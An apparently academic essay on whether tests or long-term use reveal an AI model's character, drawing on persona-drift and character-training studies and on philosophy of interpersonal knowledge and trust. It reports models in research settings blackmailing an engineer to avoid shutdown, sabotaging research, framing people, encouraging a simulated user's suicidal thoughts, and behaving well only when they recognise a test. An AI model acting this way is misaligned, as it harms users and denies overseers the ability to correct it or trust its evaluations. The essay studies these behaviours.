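Asking a model about its character would be much easier than testing it in many situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined whether such answers predict behaviour. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to an assistant. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and ten people said which they preferred. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per dilemma, and used another model to sort the answers into the two actions.

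The models' descriptions of themselves predicted their advice poorly. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues made this comparison only on dilemmas that divided people, so a model could not do well just by choosing the obviously sensible action. Some models also gave rash advice where people agreed. One user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but the model Grok 4 recommended booking.

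Individual models were very consistent when they faced the same dilemma again. Even where people were evenly split, on average more than 91% of a model's 20 answers favoured the same action. Like the 0.79 correlation for copying from an answer key, this shows stability within a situation but doesn't show what happens in others. The study is also limited because it required models to commit to one action and measured advice rather than action. A model that tells a user to book a trip may not act impulsively when it controls the money itself.

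*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between self-description and behaviour. Models answered questions from an online forum and judged one another's answers against written criteria, which they were not shown when answering. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but ranked sixth of eight when the other models judged it. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and ranked third.

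Chang and colleagues also measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its instructions. They scored all 25 combinations of five models and five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the model for the other 21%. They take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

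These percentages depend on which personas and models were compared, so they do not show that the prompt determines four-fifths of a model's character. The persona's share would have been smaller if the five personas had been more alike, and larger if the five models had been. Each score also averages over many questions, so the split leaves out variation from one question to the next. Since the two shares add up to 100%, the model's share presumably also includes cases in which one model responded unusually to one persona, which would be if-then patterns that the split conceals.

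Changing the questions affected some models' kindness rankings more than others. Among five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the forum questions, on prompts volunteers wrote to an assistant and on a set of moral dilemmas. Grok 4 ranked fourth on the forum questions but a close second on the volunteers' prompts. A tester with only the forum results would have correctly predicted Gemini's rank on the volunteers' prompts but underestimated Grok's.

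### Drift in long conversations

A model's character may also change within a single conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one proposed explanation, that the system prompt loses influence because it makes up less and less of the text as the conversation grows.

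Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside three models with public weights. They had each model play up to 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the activations for the model's ordinary assistant character, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to that ordinary character.

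The researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their assistant character while they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user sought emotional support or pressed them about the nature of AI. Models further from the assistant character were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one conversation, a model that had drifted encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. But distance alone does not make a model dangerous, since a model playing an angel moved about as far as one playing a demon and answered fewer harmful requests.

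Most of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured was a response to the user's latest message. The content of that message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This looks more like a reaction to certain kinds of message than a gradual change. If so, a tester may be able to produce much of the effect without a long conversation, by sending the kind of message that causes it. But the tester has to think of that message, and users tend to write one like it only after the conversation has led up to it.

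Real sessions can be far longer than 15 turns. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) collected 57 sessions of programmers working with a coding agent, and tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns. They copied the session at 12 points, asked each copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect later results. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that said it had no preference after the filler might say it preferred Python after the real session. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely their answers kept to the usual assistant manner.

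This drift often appeared by the earliest point measured and then persisted, so it did not simply build up with length. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a comparable effect. A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models that Ding and colleagues tried it on, although their control experiments suggest that other interruptions may work too. Most of the 23 models were continuing a session started by a different model, so they may partly have imitated its style. A model that says it likes Python is not misbehaving, although some drifted models also wrote longer answers and broke formatting instructions.

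Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models in character, whereas Ding and colleagues found drift after coding. These results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured the models during coding, and Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. The direction of drift also varies. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models told to be cold became warmer over 100 turns, and models told to be sarcastic became less hostile. These models moved back towards their trained manner, while the models in the therapy-like conversations moved away from theirs.

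### Training a broader character

A developer who finds that a model's good behaviour depends on the situation can try to train a disposition that covers more situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this. In earlier experiments, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also gave good ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

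Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, where it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

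Other training did carry over. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no tools and no dilemma of its own, gave careful advice. Training on these conversations improved the test results as much as training on the set of test-like examples, which was about 28 times larger, and did better in the audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The effect of the advice training suggests that what a model recommends and what it does can have a common basis.

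Whether situationism is true of a model therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it. Scores on the test-like dilemmas did not show how broad the trained disposition was, but audits with unfamiliar situations did, without ongoing interaction. Such audits cannot cover every situation, and new failures keep appearing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four more kinds of failure in agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

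In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) sets a higher standard for character. Drawing on Aristotle, Zare argues that an agent needs a body with something at stake, a continuous history and a sense of self that ties this history to lasting values, and that current models lack these. Even if Zare is right, a model can have dispositions regular enough to predict. Zare also asks developers for evidence that good behaviour survives changes in circumstances and incentives, which is close to the recommendation drawn from the training experiments.

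### Which system has the disposition

In February 2026, a personal assistant named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by saying it could not reach the user and referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the software around the model. The software included Paul's instructions in the system prompt when a session began but left them out whenever the session resumed, even though the conversation history remained.

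Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with the same model. In sessions where an automated status check came before the user's message, 37 of 40 failed without the instructions, and none of 20 failed when the software sent them every time. A lively conversation with a person could sustain the persona for a while after the instructions were gone. The change was sometimes invisible, because assistants could return to normal conversation after a failure without returning to the persona. Of 18 that did return to normal conversation, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking, compared with all 17 in a control group that had kept the instructions.

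The model has a disposition to act as Paul when it receives Paul's instructions. The disposition to act as Paul could also be attributed to the whole product, since the weights and the remembered conversation were the same in both conditions. The choice between these descriptions depends on what counts as part of the system (θ) and what counts as part of its situation (π). If the system is only the weights, the personas in the *EigenBench* experiment are situations, and 79% of the variation came from circumstances. If the persona is part of the system, the experiment compared 25 systems, and all of the variation was between them.

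The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what people are addressing when they talk to a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the candidates he considers. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one context to another. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may pass between servers in different states and each server handles many conversations at once. A third candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. But a service may switch models partway through, and Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing. He therefore favours the thread, a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the previous one. *Are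 LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably even though no single machine holds it.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a thread can change character abruptly. One instruction to play a villain reverses the beliefs and desires the chatbot seems to have, and it is unclear whether the user is then talking to something else. Beckmann and Butlin take personas more seriously than Chalmers does and consider two further views that tie the individual to a persona, either within one conversation or across the model's conversations.

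The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to count as an individual. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next too weakly. They reply that the network passes on much more than words. It stores intermediate results for each piece of text and reuses them later, and in one fairly small model about 64,000 such links feed into the 101st piece of text alone. This may bear on whether there is a mind in the conversation, but it matters less for predicting behaviour, because the stored results depend only on the weights and the text so far. Anyone who has both can rebuild them, which is why Ding and colleagues could copy a session and question the copy.

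We don't have to choose between these candidates to attribute dispositions, because several things can have related dispositions at once. A weak chair leg is disposed to snap, and the chair is disposed to collapse. Whether the interlocutor stays the same doesn't settle what a user knows either. On Chalmers's view, every new conversation brings a new interlocutor, but a user's experience still carries over because the weights and instructions are the same. If the service switches models partway through a conversation, the interlocutor may stay the same but behave differently.

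### What carries over when something is replaced

What someone has learned about an AI system carries over to a changed system to a different extent depending on where the disposition lies.

| Where the disposition lies | New prompt, tools or memory | New weights under the same name | New user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Carries over if earlier tests covered similar prompts | Starts again, apart from what similar models have in common | Carries over if earlier tests covered similar users |
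| The trained character | Carries over while the model stays in character | Carries over if the new training produced the same character | Carries over unless the user draws the model out of character |
| The model with its prompt, tools and memory | Starts again for any behaviour the change could affect | Starts again | Carries over if the product treats both users alike |
| The model together with its user | The user's habits carry over, but their effects may change | The user's habits carry over, but their effects may change | Starts again |

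A user who changes models seldom has to learn the new one's dispositions from nothing. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared ten models from different families and found that on average at least 83% of them recommended the same action, even on dilemmas that divided people. If 83% of models favour one action, two models chosen at random will agree about 72% of the time, so a user who changed to a model from another family could expect different advice on more than a quarter of such dilemmas. What the user knew about the old model would be a reasonable first guess about the new one, but the user would still need to check it.

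When a company releases a new version under the same name, a shared character is only limited evidence of how the new version will behave. Anthropic aims to give its Claude models a common character, and the name makes some difference to behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional dilemma if the AI in the story had a different name. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differed greatly in unfamiliar situations. A customer who switched from Opus to Sonnet would have had good reason to expect a similar manner, but much less reason to expect the same conduct under pressure.

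A new version that inherits old conversations may seem unchanged because it recalls the user's projects and uses familiar phrases. On Chalmers's view, it may even be the same interlocutor. But its responses to situations that never came up in those conversations still depend on the new weights. The assistants that stopped speaking as Paul kept chatting normally, so neither the shared history nor the normal conversation showed whether the persona still governed their responses.

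If the disposition belongs to the whole product, a change to the product's software can undo what a test established. Fraile Navarro therefore recommends treating the way a system restores its sessions and prompts as part of the agent's behavioural state. Taken strictly, this would make knowledge of a product almost impossible to keep, because companies constantly adjust prompts and tools. Developers need to know which adjustments affect which behaviours. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes giving each version of a system a profile of its dispositions, restricted to particular fields of use, with continued monitoring for drift. The paper offers no data on whether such a profile would predict behaviour.

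The argument for including the user in the system is that users strongly affect what a model does. Someone who asks only for help with code and someone who confides in the model may give different but accurate descriptions of it, and neither can vouch for how it will behave with the other. Before release, a developer can simulate both kinds of user, as Lu and colleagues did. Simulation leaves out the influence of a particular person's habits over months, and a new version may respond to those habits differently.

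## Knowing facts about an agent and knowing the agent

Someone who has worked with the same AI assistant every day for a year may claim to know it in a way that no test report could match. The user might mean only that they have learned more facts about the assistant than its testers did. But they might also mean that they know it personally, as people know friends and colleagues but not celebrities they have only read about. Philosophers call this interpersonal knowledge and distinguish it from knowing facts about someone. If people can have such knowledge of AI systems, a developer could know every relevant fact about a model and still not know it in this way.

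### Two meanings of "know"

Matthew Benton's *Epistemology Personalized* (2017) begins with evidence from language. English speakers use "know" for both facts and people, but Spanish speakers use *saber* for facts and *conocer* for people and places. German has *wissen* and *kennen*, French has *savoir* and *connaître*, and Hebrew and Chinese also have separate verbs. In these languages, speakers cannot use the acquaintance verb for a person or city they have only heard about.

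Linguists also test whether a word has one meaning or two by checking whether a speaker can use it once to cover two cases. "Jack knows that the Cubs won, and the Red Sox, too" and "Marge knows John, and Barry, too" are both good English. But "Hannah knows that penguins waddle, and Ted, John" is not, which suggests that knowing a fact and knowing John are different relations. The results are less clear on whether knowing people differs from knowing places or subjects. "Jason knows philosophy, and Boston, too" sounds odd, but "Walter knows London, and its Lord Mayor" sounds fine. Benton therefore regards these results as only suggestive.

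He gives more weight to cases where a person has two names. If Lisa knows Will personally, and Will is also called Liam, then Lisa knows Liam, even if she has never heard that name. Knowledge of facts does not carry over from one name to the other, since Lisa may know who Will is without knowing who Liam is. Knowing someone personally is a relation to that person, whatever name or description is used.

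### Three grades of involvement

Juan and Julia have sat on the same large committee for years. Each knows the other's name and job and has heard the other make suggestions in meetings and talk to colleagues, but they have never spoken to each other. Benton thinks it is intuitively clear that they do not know each other personally, although each knows a lot about the other and learned some of it firsthand.

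He explains the case by distinguishing three grades of personal involvement. At the first grade, someone learns facts about a person without any experience of that person, usually from what other people say. At the second, they learn by perceiving the person, which can also teach them things that are hard to put into words, such as the person's mannerisms. At the third, they treat the person as a "you", offering some of their own thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions and paying attention to what the person offers in return. Juan and Julia have reached only the second grade.

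Knowing someone personally requires the third grade of involvement from both people. Benton states this as a condition that he calls Encounter. One person, S, knows another, R, personally only if:

- S has had reciprocal causal contact with R, in which
- S treats R as a "you", and
- R treats S as a "you".

A stalker who watches from a distance fails the Encounter condition because neither he nor his target addresses the other. Two strangers who happen to write to each other also fail it if both letters get lost, since each has addressed the other but they have had no contact. Pen pals who never meet can satisfy it, so it does not require physical presence. Benton offers these as necessary conditions and doubts that anyone can find a sufficient set.

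Benton also proposes a principle called Symmetry, on which S knows R personally only if R knows S personally, though one may know the other better. If a man's friend loses all memory of him, Benton thinks the man no longer knows the friend personally, even though he still remembers the friend and everything they did together. In a later paper (2025), Benton keeps Symmetry but says that little of his argument there depends on it.

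### Whether it is more than knowing facts

Interpersonal knowledge might be a distinct kind of knowledge, or it might be ordinary knowledge that people acquire in a distinctive way. A talk abstract for the University of Oxford's *The Ockham Society* (2023) draws this distinction. If acquaintance is only a way of learning facts, testers may be able to learn the same facts about an AI system in other ways.

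Reductionists hold that knowing someone personally consists of knowing enough facts about them, learned in the right way. Matheson (2010) develops such a view in *Knowing Persons*, where personal knowledge is knowledge of facts that the known person actively communicates through testimony. This would explain why such knowledge is hard to pass on. If Ana tells Ben about a childhood fear and Ben repeats it to Carl, Carl learns the same fact, but Ana has not confided in him.

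Benton replies that a reductionist has to explain why the linguistic tests separate the two uses of "know" if both concern facts, and what is missing when someone has all the facts about a person but doesn't know them. A biographer may know more about her subject than he knew about himself, but if he died before they met, she never knew him. After a friend dies, we say "I knew her well" in the past tense, but we still say "I know that she loved cats".

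The biographer poses little problem for a reductionist like Matheson, because her subject never told her anything. The cases of death and amnesia are harder, because the knower learned the facts in the right way and still has them, yet something has ended. A reductionist could also require that the other person be alive and remember the relationship, but then personal knowledge would no longer consist only of what the knower has learned.

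Others reject the reduction for different reasons. Bonnie Talbert, whose 2015 paper Benton discusses, thinks that knowing someone well depends on skill at interacting with that particular person, developed through shared experiences. For example, a woman may know how to calm her brother down without being able to explain how. Talbert also says that the other person "must consent to be known". David Lauer goes further in "What Is It to Know Someone?" (2014). In *The Second Person*, Conant and Rödl (2014) summarise his view as holding that knowledge of a person consists partly in the activity of the person known. On this view, nobody can know a person who takes no part, although a geologist can know a rock without the rock doing anything.

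Farkas (2023), in *The Lives of Others*, agrees that knowing someone does not reduce to knowing facts, but concludes that it isn't strictly knowledge at all. She compares it with "knowing" someone in the biblical sense. People learn things about each other by having sex, perhaps including things they couldn't learn any other way, but the phrase refers to the sex and not to what they learn. Similarly, someone who says "I knew a girl in school" means that the relationship has ended, though they may still remember every fact they knew about her. Farkas thinks such relationships matter a great deal but are not a subject for the theory of knowledge.

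The title of Farkas's paper comes from a film about an officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, who listens in on a writer's private life. The two men never speak to each other, but the officer hears the writer's most revealing conversations. If friends can hear joy or despair directly in someone's voice, so can he. Farkas sees no difference between the officer and a friend in what they learn or how they learn it, though friends usually know more because people talk, argue and react more around them.

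The linguistic evidence cannot settle the dispute between Benton and Farkas, because both accept that "know" has two meanings. Using the past tense after someone dies also fits both views, since a death ends a relationship as well as any knowledge that depends on it. In *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, Benton replies to Farkas that encounters also change what people know about each other. People who meet organise their facts, impressions and skills into a perspective, which guides what each notices about the other and how they interpret it. Close friends seem to have such perspectives, but the Stasi officer probably has one too, because he becomes so absorbed in the writer's life, and Benton allows that people can form perspectives on others from a distance.

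### Testers, transcript readers and users

Someone who knows an AI model only from its benchmark scores is at the first grade of involvement. So is a researcher who reads only the scores that a judge model gave the model's transcripts. A researcher who reads the transcripts themselves is at the second grade, because they contain the model's own words, and reading them is like overhearing Julia in a meeting. A tester who talks with a model for weeks can reach the third grade, at least on the tester's side, by treating the model as a "you".

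A daily user can also treat an assistant as a "you" in Benton's sense, but may not. Someone who has it reformat a spreadsheet every morning, and takes no interest in anything else it might offer, could use it for years without doing so, even if the instructions contain the word "you".

These grades do not match the division between evaluation and interaction, since people can talk with a model before its release and merely observe it afterwards. If personal acquaintance with a model has special value, developers have a reason to have people talk with it at length before release, but it does not follow that the relevant knowledge can come only afterwards.

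Testers often pretend to be someone else, such as a technician who needs a password. Benton discusses a similar case in which a conman, Conrad, meets Beatrice many times and constantly misrepresents himself. Benton holds that Beatrice still knows Conrad personally, even though most of what she believes about him is false. If so, a tester's pretence would not prevent interpersonal knowledge either.

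A model can also be like the conman if it behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The tester, like Beatrice, may then know the model personally but be wrong about what it would do elsewhere. According to Benton, Talbert makes sincerity a condition of knowing someone well. On Talbert's account, then, the tester would not know this model well however long they talked.

### Whether a model can treat its user as a "you"

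It is unclear whether a model can satisfy Encounter, because it is unclear whether the model treats the user as a "you". Other parts of the condition are easy to meet. The user's words affect the model's replies and the replies affect what the user writes next, so the two have reciprocal causal contact. The user can also choose to treat the model as a "you".

Benton requires people to offer thoughts, words, attitudes "or" emotions, so words alone might be enough. On this undemanding reading, a model meets the requirement, because it offers the user words, addresses the user as "you" and responds to what the user has said. On a more demanding reading, the words have to express a point of view that belongs to the model. This reading fits the rest of Benton's account better. He describes interpersonal knowledge as a "state of minds", in the plural, and says that there must be a mind there for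 someone to know. He also allows that infants may know the people who care for them, even though infants have no language. Infants do have a point of view, which a model may lack despite its fluent language.

Naomi Eilan takes a stricter view in *On Knowing I am Not Alone in the Universe*. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Buber, she argues that a person can think of someone as "you" only if that someone thinks of the person in the same way. Otherwise the attempt fails, as it does when someone tries to think about "that man over there" and nobody is there. Eilan doesn't require sophisticated thought, since she includes the exchanges that babies have with adults from about three months, but she does require a first-person perspective on both sides. If a model has no such perspective, then on this view its user cannot think of it as "you", even if the user types "you" and feels addressed in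 return.

A user cannot tell whether they know someone by reflecting on what the conversation is like. In his later paper, Benton imagines that you have chatted with someone online for weeks and begin to suspect that it is an AI bot. He stipulates that the bot would not be a person, which leaves open whether some other AI could be. You stop believing that you know anyone through these chats, but then you meet your correspondent and find that they are human. Benton concludes that you had known each other for much of the time when you were in doubt. The example shows that someone can know another person without believing that they do. If the correspondent had been a bot, you would have known nobody, even if the messages had been the same.

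Farkas reaches a similar conclusion from her view that a person's experiences could be the same even if nobody else existed. She would be happy to eat a perfectly simulated steak but would be devastated to learn that her friends were computer programs. Her experience of them would have been the same, but other people matter to us for more than their effect on us. A user's feeling of closeness to a model therefore doesn't show that there is anybody to know.

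If models cannot treat users as a "you", nobody knows a model personally, whether they encountered it before or after its release. Benton says explicitly that one-sided involvement does not amount to interpersonal knowledge. So users would have no interpersonal knowledge of a model that a developer with only test results lacks.

Benton argues that people should vouch for someone only if they know that person personally and judge them trustworthy from that personal knowledge. If nobody can know a model personally, a tester can report favourable evidence about it but cannot properly vouch for it.

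Users would still learn a great deal from working with a model. Part of what Talbert describes might apply even if the model has no mind, because people develop skills with particular objects as well as with particular people. A cellist learns how to get a good sound from an old and difficult cello. An experienced user may similarly learn how to phrase a request so that a model checks its own work, and may find this hard to write down for a colleague. This is an advantage of taking part, although a tester can develop the same skill before release. The advantage is also narrow, because a user can know how to get good work from a model without knowing how it would respond to someone who wanted help with a crime.

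If models can treat users as a "you", people may already know them personally, but this knowledge would be oddly separate from the ability to predict them. An assistant that keeps no record of past conversations is like the friend with amnesia. When a conversation ends, the assistant no longer knows the user, so by Symmetry the user no longer knows it personally. Yet the user can predict its behaviour in the next conversation just as well, because the weights are the same.

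If a service switches models partway through a conversation, then on Chalmers's view the user may still know the same interlocutor personally, but predictions based on its earlier replies may now be wrong.

Interpersonal knowledge of a model would also be more one-sided than friendship. Benton emphasises that people who get to know each other let each other influence how they understand themselves. A long conversation may change how a user thinks and writes, but it does not alter the model's weights. It affects the model only while it remains in the model's input or in a stored memory.

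On Matheson's account, knowing a model personally would depend on what it communicates about itself. Such communication is a weak basis for predicting its behavior, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted the advice they gave. False statements also don't give the listener knowledge of what they describe. Even if we grant that a model can confide in someone, it could therefore talk about its character for hours and leave its user with little personal knowledge of it.

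### What acquaintance adds to prediction

Benton argues that knowing someone personally can justify a prediction that the facts alone would not. In his example, Tom has promised to do something by a certain time. Jill and Sam have the same evidence about his promise and his reliability, perhaps because Jill has told Sam all of it, but only Jill knows Tom personally. The time comes and Tom has not done it. Benton thinks Jill can reasonably keep expecting him to do it for longer than Sam can, and can justify this by saying "Because I know Tom". He adds that lawyers would rather call an eyewitness, or a character witness who knows the accused, than someone who has learned the same facts from others.

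A reductionist can explain these cases differently. Benton himself says that people value first-hand learning because it is less open to doubt and failures of memory, but reductionists already accept that how Jill learned about Tom matters. In real life, Jill would probably also have noticed things about Tom that she could not describe to Sam, so her evidence would be better than his. The argument also concerns what Jill is entitled to believe, not how often she would be right. If Tom were a conman like Conrad, she would take longer to discover her mistake. An engineer who has worked closely with a model for months and excuses its first strange failure could be making the same mistake.

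Benton's account gives a further reason not to expect too much from acquaintance. He holds that someone can know any number of facts about a person without knowing the person, and can know a person without knowing any particular set of facts about them. In one of his examples, a girl named Lydia gets to know James, who keeps the shop where she buys candy, though neither knows that he is her father. Benton accepts that knowing someone usually involves knowing many facts about them, and may always involve knowing some. But it does not guarantee knowledge of any particular fact, including what the person would do under pressure.

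An AI system's dispositions are also facts about it. Someone who knows a model personally, if that is possible, may therefore still predict its behaviour wrongly, just as Beatrice was mistaken about Conrad. Accurate predictions do not require personal knowledge either, since the Stasi officer could have predicted much of what the writer would do.

The claim that only interaction gives knowledge of an AI system may therefore be true of interpersonal knowledge and false of knowledge of dispositions. If we accept Encounter, the claim is true of interpersonal knowledge because interaction is part of what such knowledge is. This does not show that a developer who relies on tests cannot know what a model would do. To show that, a critic of evaluation has to argue that real use provides evidence about dispositions that tests cannot.

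The Stasi officer's case gives some support to those who emphasise interaction. He learned so much because the writer had friends to talk to, and he would have learned far less from a man who lived alone. Similarly, some of a model's dispositions appear only in an exchange, such as a tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects for the third time. But the person who learns from the exchange need not be the one who objects, and an auditor model can play the user. Participants can also choose their next question in light of the last answer, which someone reading an old transcript cannot do. But a reader who can send new questions to a tester has much the same advantage, and the two can work this way before the model is released.

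## What trust requires one to know

Tests may not be enough, partly because people want to trust AI systems as well as predict them. A test can show that a model behaved well, but trusting the model might require knowing why it did. If so, a developer could predict its behaviour accurately and still not know enough to trust it. Whether this argument works depends on what trust is, and philosophers disagree about that.

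Most philosophers treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. You might trust your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, A has to accept being vulnerable to B and rely on B to be both competent and willing to do X. People also say that they trust someone with no task in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that most philosophers think this general trust derives from trust in particular matters, although Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without thinking of any task. The three-part form is more useful for AI models because their competence is so uneven. A programmer may reasonably trust an assistant to rename a variable throughout a program but not to decide which files to delete.

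### Trust and reliance

We rely on alarm clocks and chairs, but many philosophers deny that we trust them. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, and that expectation can be weak. Richard Holton says that to rely on something happening, a person only has to plan on it, and others add that the person may even doubt that it will happen. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* emphasises that people can also have practical reasons to rely on something they don't trust. A clinic with no radiologist may have good reason to rely on a diagnostic model, but the staff shortage is no reason to trust it.

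Annette Baier started much of the modern debate in 1986 by pointing out that we feel disappointed when something we merely relied on fails, but may feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down. She explained this difference by saying that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, so a blackmailer who relies on a victim to pay does not trust the victim. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. They add that relying on goodwill is not enough for trust, because a con artist relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

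Holton argues that to trust people we have to treat them as responsible for their actions and be ready to feel betrayed if they fail us. Katherine Hawley objects that her partner could rely on her to make dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person, without trusting her to do it. She thinks the missing element is a commitment. If you always bring too much lunch to work and I eat your leftovers, I rely on you, but you haven't committed to feeding me. If we regularly eat together and have discussed tomorrow's lunch, I can reasonably feel betrayed when you bring none. Hawley doesn't think your motive for keeping the commitment matters. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to the commitment view, in which a sailor struggling in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were already in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the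 rescuers did their duty.

Other theorists do not separate trust from reliance. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, we trust people whenever we judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, recognises a similar sense of the word, predictive trust. In this sense, someone who trusts the ice on a pond relies on it and believes it will hold.

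The theories therefore differ in what A has to know, or at least reasonably believe, about B.

| Account | What A has to know | What this means for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B will probably do X | A good forecast of its behaviour is enough |
| Baier | B will do X out of goodwill | A also has to know that the model has goodwill and acts on it |
| Holton | B is responsible for its actions | A has to know whether a model can be responsible for anything |
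| Hawley | B has a commitment to do X and will do it | A needs a forecast and a commitment, which may be the developer's |

On a risk-assessment view, pre-deployment evaluation could in principle provide all the knowledge that trust requires. On Hawley's view it could provide most of it, since commitments are often on record. Baier's requirement is the hardest for evaluation to meet, because evaluators can forecast a system's behavior accurately without learning whether it has goodwill.

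### Hardin on interests and experience

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that trust usually depends on the other person's interests. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". You value our relationship and want it to continue, so you have your own reason to take my interests seriously in the matter at hand. A plumber who hopes for more work from a customer has a reason to fix the leak properly, even if he doesn't care for the customer.

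On this account, the customer has to know something about the plumber's interests to trust him, but doesn't have to know him well. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) treats long, close relationships as only one source of the relevant knowledge. He objects to theories that base trust on an objective calculation of risks and benefits, because people have to decide using whatever they happen to know, and much of that comes from experience. Someone who was treated badly early in life may trust less as an adult, and so miss chances to cooperate with people who would have treated them well and to learn that their distrust was mistaken.

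People probably learn whether to trust AI in much the same way. Someone who gave up on chatbots after an early one invented a legal case has no experience of later models that might change their mind. Someone who has had good experiences with one assistant may trust an unrelated one too readily. Hardin's account describes how such people form their beliefs, but it supports the case for ongoing interaction less than one might expect, since users can also learn which systems to trust from a published test result or a colleague's warning. *Democratic Epistemology and Accountability* (Hardin 2009) describes street-level epistemology as a subjective account of what ordinary people know, which doesn't set the standard for knowledge in a field such as physics, and a regulator needs the more public kind of knowledge found in such fields.

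The usual counterexample to Hardin's encapsulated-interest account of trust is a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so he can daydream about having sex with them. He values the relationship and considers many of their interests, so he is trustworthy on Hardin's account. But the women also have an interest in not being objectified, which he can ignore as long as they don't know about the daydreams. If they knew, they would not call him trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Hardin has described reliability, not trustworthiness.

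The employer's motive would be objectionable even if he always behaved well, but it also affects what he would do. If he lost interest in one of the women, he would lose his reason to treat her well, and she could not have predicted this from years of good treatment. Knowing a person's motive is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about prediction, because it bears on how that person would behave in new conditions.

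Thomas Simpson argues that trust usually secures more stable cooperation than threats or deception. If I threaten or deceive you into doing something, you lose your reason to do it once you escape the threat or discover the deceit. If you accept my trust and see it as a reason to do what I ask, you are likely to keep doing it through more changes of circumstance. Simpson notes that there are exceptions, since abusive relationships and authoritarian regimes can last a long time.

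An AI model probably has no interest in continuing a relationship. An assistant with no memory of past conversations has no record of a user who has left. Training might still give a model a tendency to keep people coming back, if developers reward it for doing so, but that would not make it trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, discuss the philosopher J. Adam Carter's example of YouTube's recommender system, which engineers optimised to keep people watching. It might do this very well by promoting conspiracy theories. The recommender would then resemble the sexist employer, serving its viewers' interests only as far as this keeps them watching.

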